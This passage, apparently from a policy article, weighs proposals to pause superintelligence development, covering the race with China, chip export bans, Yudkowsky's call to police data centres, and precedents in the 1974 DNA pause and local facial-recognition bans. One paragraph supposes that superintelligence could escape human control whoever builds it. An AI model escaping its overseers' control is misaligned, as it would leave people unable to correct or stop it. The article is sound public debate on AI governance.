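President Trump objects that a halt would let China overtake the United States. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", he said in September. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have said they would support slowing down if others did too. Some people in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The British AI Security Institute found that downloadable models trail the leading closed ones in hacking by only months, so if only American companies stopped, the halt might delay a dangerous capability by less than a year.

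The sponsors have two replies. Both bills would use American control over technology to pressure other countries, and the September bill would also require the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The moratorium bill would ban exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws on safety, workers and the environment. Hardly any country has such laws, so the ban would cut off allies as well as China. This could persuade some governments to negotiate, but it would also give all of them a reason to develop their own chips.

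Their other reply is that winning the race to build superintelligence is worthless if the winner cannot control it. This is persuasive to people who expect superintelligence to escape control whoever builds it, but those who think the danger lies in who owns it will conclude that winning matters. The disagreement about China is therefore partly about how AI works.

An international ban would also need policing. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which provided for no routine inspections, and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, has proposed that governments track sales of advanced chips and be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. Few governments would agree to that on the present evidence. But AI training needs far more equipment than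 a biological laboratory does, so inspectors would have a better chance of finding an illegal project early.

### Restraint in biology and policing

Biologists paused some of their own research in 1974. That July, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Nobody had been harmed, but they feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

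About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions that matched the risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The precautions included using bacteria weakened so they could not survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued binding rules for its grant holders in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

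The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted because few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public money, and everyone could see how the pause would end. Scientists also used the time to make the research safer. Frontier AI similarly has few developers and an uncertain but possibly severe risk, but more money is at stake, since nobody in 1974 had customers or investors waiting for the results. Corporate researchers have also dominated frontier AI for years. Paul Berg, who led the call for the 1974 pause, wrote in Nature in 2008 that scientists should act early, because it would be too late once corporate researchers dominated a field.

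American limits on facial recognition are closer to refusal. More than 20 cities and states banned or restricted police use of it, according to Zuckerman. Such a rule is fairly easy to write and enforce, because it covers one use by one public body, and the council that passes it usually controls that body's budget. New Orleans and Virginia both loosened their restrictions in 2022, when officials wanted the technology to help solve crimes. The architects' ban on execution chambers has lasted better, as architects had no similar reason to reverse it.

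Police also got around the bans that remained. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A country that banned frontier models would have a similar problem if its citizens could use foreign ones over the internet.
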